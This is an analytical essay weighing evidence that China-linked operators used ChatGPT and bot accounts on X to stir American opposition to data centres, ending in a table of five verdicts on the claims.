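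Some of the coverage added claims X hadn't made. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire that the bots had pushed "viral claims" (*X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*). The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* continues with "to thousands of followers". An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) calls the content misinformation, although X hadn't called any of it false and many of the posts linked to genuine news.

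### The match between ChatGPT and the posts

As with the Rybar tweets, the evidence of AI use is a match between ChatGPT's output and public posts. The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the capacity auction, based on an article in a real regional newspaper, and for comments that attributed higher prices to data centres and linked those prices to household bills. They also had it add captions to ordinary pictures of the electricity market. OpenAI found the resulting text and images on X.

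Readers again have to take OpenAI's word for the match, and Linvill's check supports it only indirectly. If X suspended the accounts soon after they posted in January, it did so months before OpenAI published anything. That would make it less likely that OpenAI mistook real Americans for an operation, but X could have suspended the accounts for spamming without knowing who or what had written the posts.

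The match also doesn't cover all 200 accounts, let alone all 200,000. OpenAI's other case shows why we shouldn't assume it does. Accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" had falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. They repeatedly amplified accounts that had posted text from OpenAI's models, but none of them appeared to have posted any themselves.

### Why OpenAI says "likely"

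OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts "likely originated in China". The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which people in China need because OpenAI doesn't allow access from there. Neither clue is conclusive, because people in Singapore and many Chinese emigrants also write simplified characters, and anyone can use a VPN.

The operators' other work is more revealing. They collected information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and asked ChatGPT for insults to post at his team's X account, though it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. They also invented Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer there to talk about America's "dark side". An American group opposed to data centres, or a rival developer, would have no reason to do either.

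OpenAI thinks the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It names neither the company nor the provinces, and doesn't say which documents it used to identify the clients. If OpenAI is right, the Chinese state was paying the company, but that doesn't show who chose the subject. A provincial official might have asked for posts about American electricity prices, or the company might have picked the topic to have material for its reports.

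Some readers of OpenAI's report dropped these qualifications. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, cites OpenAI for the claim that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing". A contractor with provincial clients might be working for Beijing, but OpenAI didn't establish that.

Outsiders can't check any of this without the prompts, the work reports or the company's contracts. X may have useful evidence, such as the IP addresses behind the accounts, but it published only the word "suspected". Linvill said the posts in the two reports were "very, very clearly connected". That ties the X accounts to the operators in OpenAI's report, but doesn't show who employed them.

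### What 90 posts could have done

None of the 59 accounts had received any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill told Business Insider. This goes a little beyond his evidence, because people can see a post without liking it. But posts from new or unknown accounts with no engagement rarely reach many people.

He had also found only 59 of the 200 accounts. Even if those 59 were a random sample, as many as eight of the 200 could have received some engagement, and he would still have had more than a 5 percent chance of missing all eight. The sample wasn't random, because he found it through one hashtag, and an account that avoided the jargon of electricity auctions might have received more engagement.

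His database also covers only X. OpenAI says the operators' material went to several platforms, and one of the operators' reports was a detailed study of how to use Facebook's groups, recommendations and adverts. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" from the data-centre campaign, but published no Breakout Scale rating for it. OpenAI gave the lowest rating, Category One, to "Tech and Tariffs", though people sometimes attribute it to the data-centre campaign. OpenAI's description of the data-centre campaign would fit Category One, or Two if posts on other platforms count.

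X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within days. It almost certainly showed the cartoons to far more Americans than the bots had.

Opposition to data centres was already large and growing. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites an August 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap that found voters evenly split on having a data centre near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. A University of Pennsylvania survey found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 percent in late winter to 61 percent in the summer. According to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026), the survey's second round ran from 16 June to 19 July, so it can't reflect any reaction to X's announcement.

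Polls can't show where an opinion came from. Someone persuaded by a bot would sincerely give a pollster the same answer as someone persuaded by their electricity bill. Timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the January posts fall between the two Heatmap polls.

The size of the change is more useful. A rise of 12 percentage points is about 30 million American adults. If all 200 accounts had posted three times each, each post would have needed to change about 50,000 minds on average to produce that rise. That rules out these posts as a main cause of the national trend. They could still have had a small effect on a few people, and some other operation that nobody has found could also have had an effect.

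Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data centre construction in his state that August. Asked on Fox News whether China was driving people's concerns, he said that China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted "by listening to and working with constituents". His word is weak evidence, because no governor would admit to following Chinese propaganda. But he also justified the freeze by saying that the proposed sites would need five times as much power as Texas could supply, which people can check.

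Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that if Abbott and Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, agreed on something, it was "probably not a Chinese psyop". Agreement between the parties makes it harder to believe that a few hundred accounts created the movement, though it doesn't rule out an operation.

### Claims that don't depend on bots

China could also have influenced the debate through its state media, paid influencers or donations to American groups. Linvill said in June that he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, also quotes him on the search for a coordinated Chinese effort: "We haven't found much."

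Alethea, which had investigated the pro-Trump reply network, published the broadest case for foreign involvement, covering Russia, China and Iran. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed Alethea's examples and found little outright fabrication aimed at Americans. Most were foreign outlets or accounts repeating American journalism, such as thermal images that PBS had broadcast. Some were more suspicious, including inauthentic pages apparently run from Bangladesh. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", but it had also warned that such activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects.

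The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a planned Utah data centre, who said he had "irrefutable" evidence that local opponents were working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, whose communications director said he had accused it of receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, similar to previous years. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

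Masley, who generally favours building, thinks the documented cases are tiny compared with the domestic backlash. He accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups that have taken up the issue, and that these groups, alongside many angry residents, helped to block projects in one or two places. If Chinese influence mattered anywhere, it was more likely through groups like these than through the accounts on X. But the groups are made up of people rather than bots, and many of their members are probably sincere.

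### Who reports the operations, and what they gain

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. OpenAI needs data centres to train and sell its models. X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that also depend on them. Both companies benefit if the public comes to associate opposition to data centres with Beijing. OpenAI was also a target of the second campaign it described, which spread false stories about stolen data.

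Woolley's point is a reason to look at what each company published rather than to discard all of it. OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed, the opposite of what a company trying to frighten people about its opponents would want to find. It wrote that the campaign was significant, but "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion". X published an alarming total but no figures for reach. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X didn't respond to a request for comment. The article's text is far more careful than its headline and calls domestic opposition "very real".

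Other participants also have interests. Alethea sells investigations of this kind. Food & Water Watch campaigns for moratoriums, so it has a strong incentive to dismiss talk of China. Linvill has less at stake, and he doesn't usually play down operations. In 2024 he and Warren criticised OpenAI for understating the reach of networks like the Iranian one.

The companies also have good reason to report small operations early. An operation that looks ineffective in January may have a real audience by the autumn, and the operators' reports describe a plan to build credible, lasting accounts. The accounts may have drawn little engagement partly because X suspended them so quickly. DiResta, who is scathing about X's announcement, agrees that failed operations are still worth disrupting.

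OpenAI also cites a precedent from 2022, when the pro-China network Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. The network later attacked two other firms in the industry. Rare earths were a priority in China's economic planning, as AI is now. OpenAI argues that early disclosure helps others recognise the same tactics, but it works best when it includes details they can use. An unexplained total of 200,000 doesn't help another platform find any accounts. Nearly three months also passed between OpenAI's report and X's.

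### What politicians did with the claim

On 4 June, six days before OpenAI published, the Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI and the president's science advisers to request a briefing, and wanted an answer by 18 June. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, reports that they claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence, citing reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a group called Power The Future. Those reports pointed to funding and similar messages but didn't establish that any government had coordinated with a particular American campaign. Nobody appears to have reported publicly that the briefing took place.

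Industry groups had been pressing for such inquiries. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) quotes the head of a group that opposes data-centre regulation, who asked the intelligence committees to investigate. TechNet, a technology industry association, welcomed the House request and called the evidence "compelling". Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, made a more defensible argument. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* quotes him saying that there were "legitimate questions about data centres" and that China was exploiting the debate.

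Trump's position hardened over the summer. On the day of the House letter, he told reporters he wasn't worried about Chinese funding. On 31 August, four days after X's announcement, he wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. On 14 September, he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and warned "Traitors" to beware.

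That week the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, might have to notify the government or face prosecution. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) believes the warning was aimed at opponents of AI. He infers this largely from the timing, since the department didn't name any protests. If he is right, the people at risk would include many who only object to a building planned near them.

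None of this added evidence about the 200 accounts. No investigator appears to have published anything new on them since Linvill's check, and X hasn't released the data an investigator would need to do so.

### Five verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Record that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts were inauthentic | Very likely for those that OpenAI and Linvill examined. For the rest of the 200,000 there is only X's word | X's list of accounts, if registration and login data showed that many belonged to real users |
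| They acted together | Very likely for the January accounts. Unknown whether all 200 belonged to one campaign | The posts and login records of the whole farm |
| They used AI | Very likely for the posts that OpenAI matched. Unknown for most of the others | OpenAI's stored outputs, if the posts turned out to be older than the text they matched |
| A state was behind them | Probably a Chinese contractor with provincial government clients. No public evidence that Beijing chose the subject | A contract, a payment or an official's instructions about data centres |
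| They fuelled the opposition | Almost certainly false as an explanation of the national trend | View counts from X and Facebook, if they showed that millions of real people had seen the posts |
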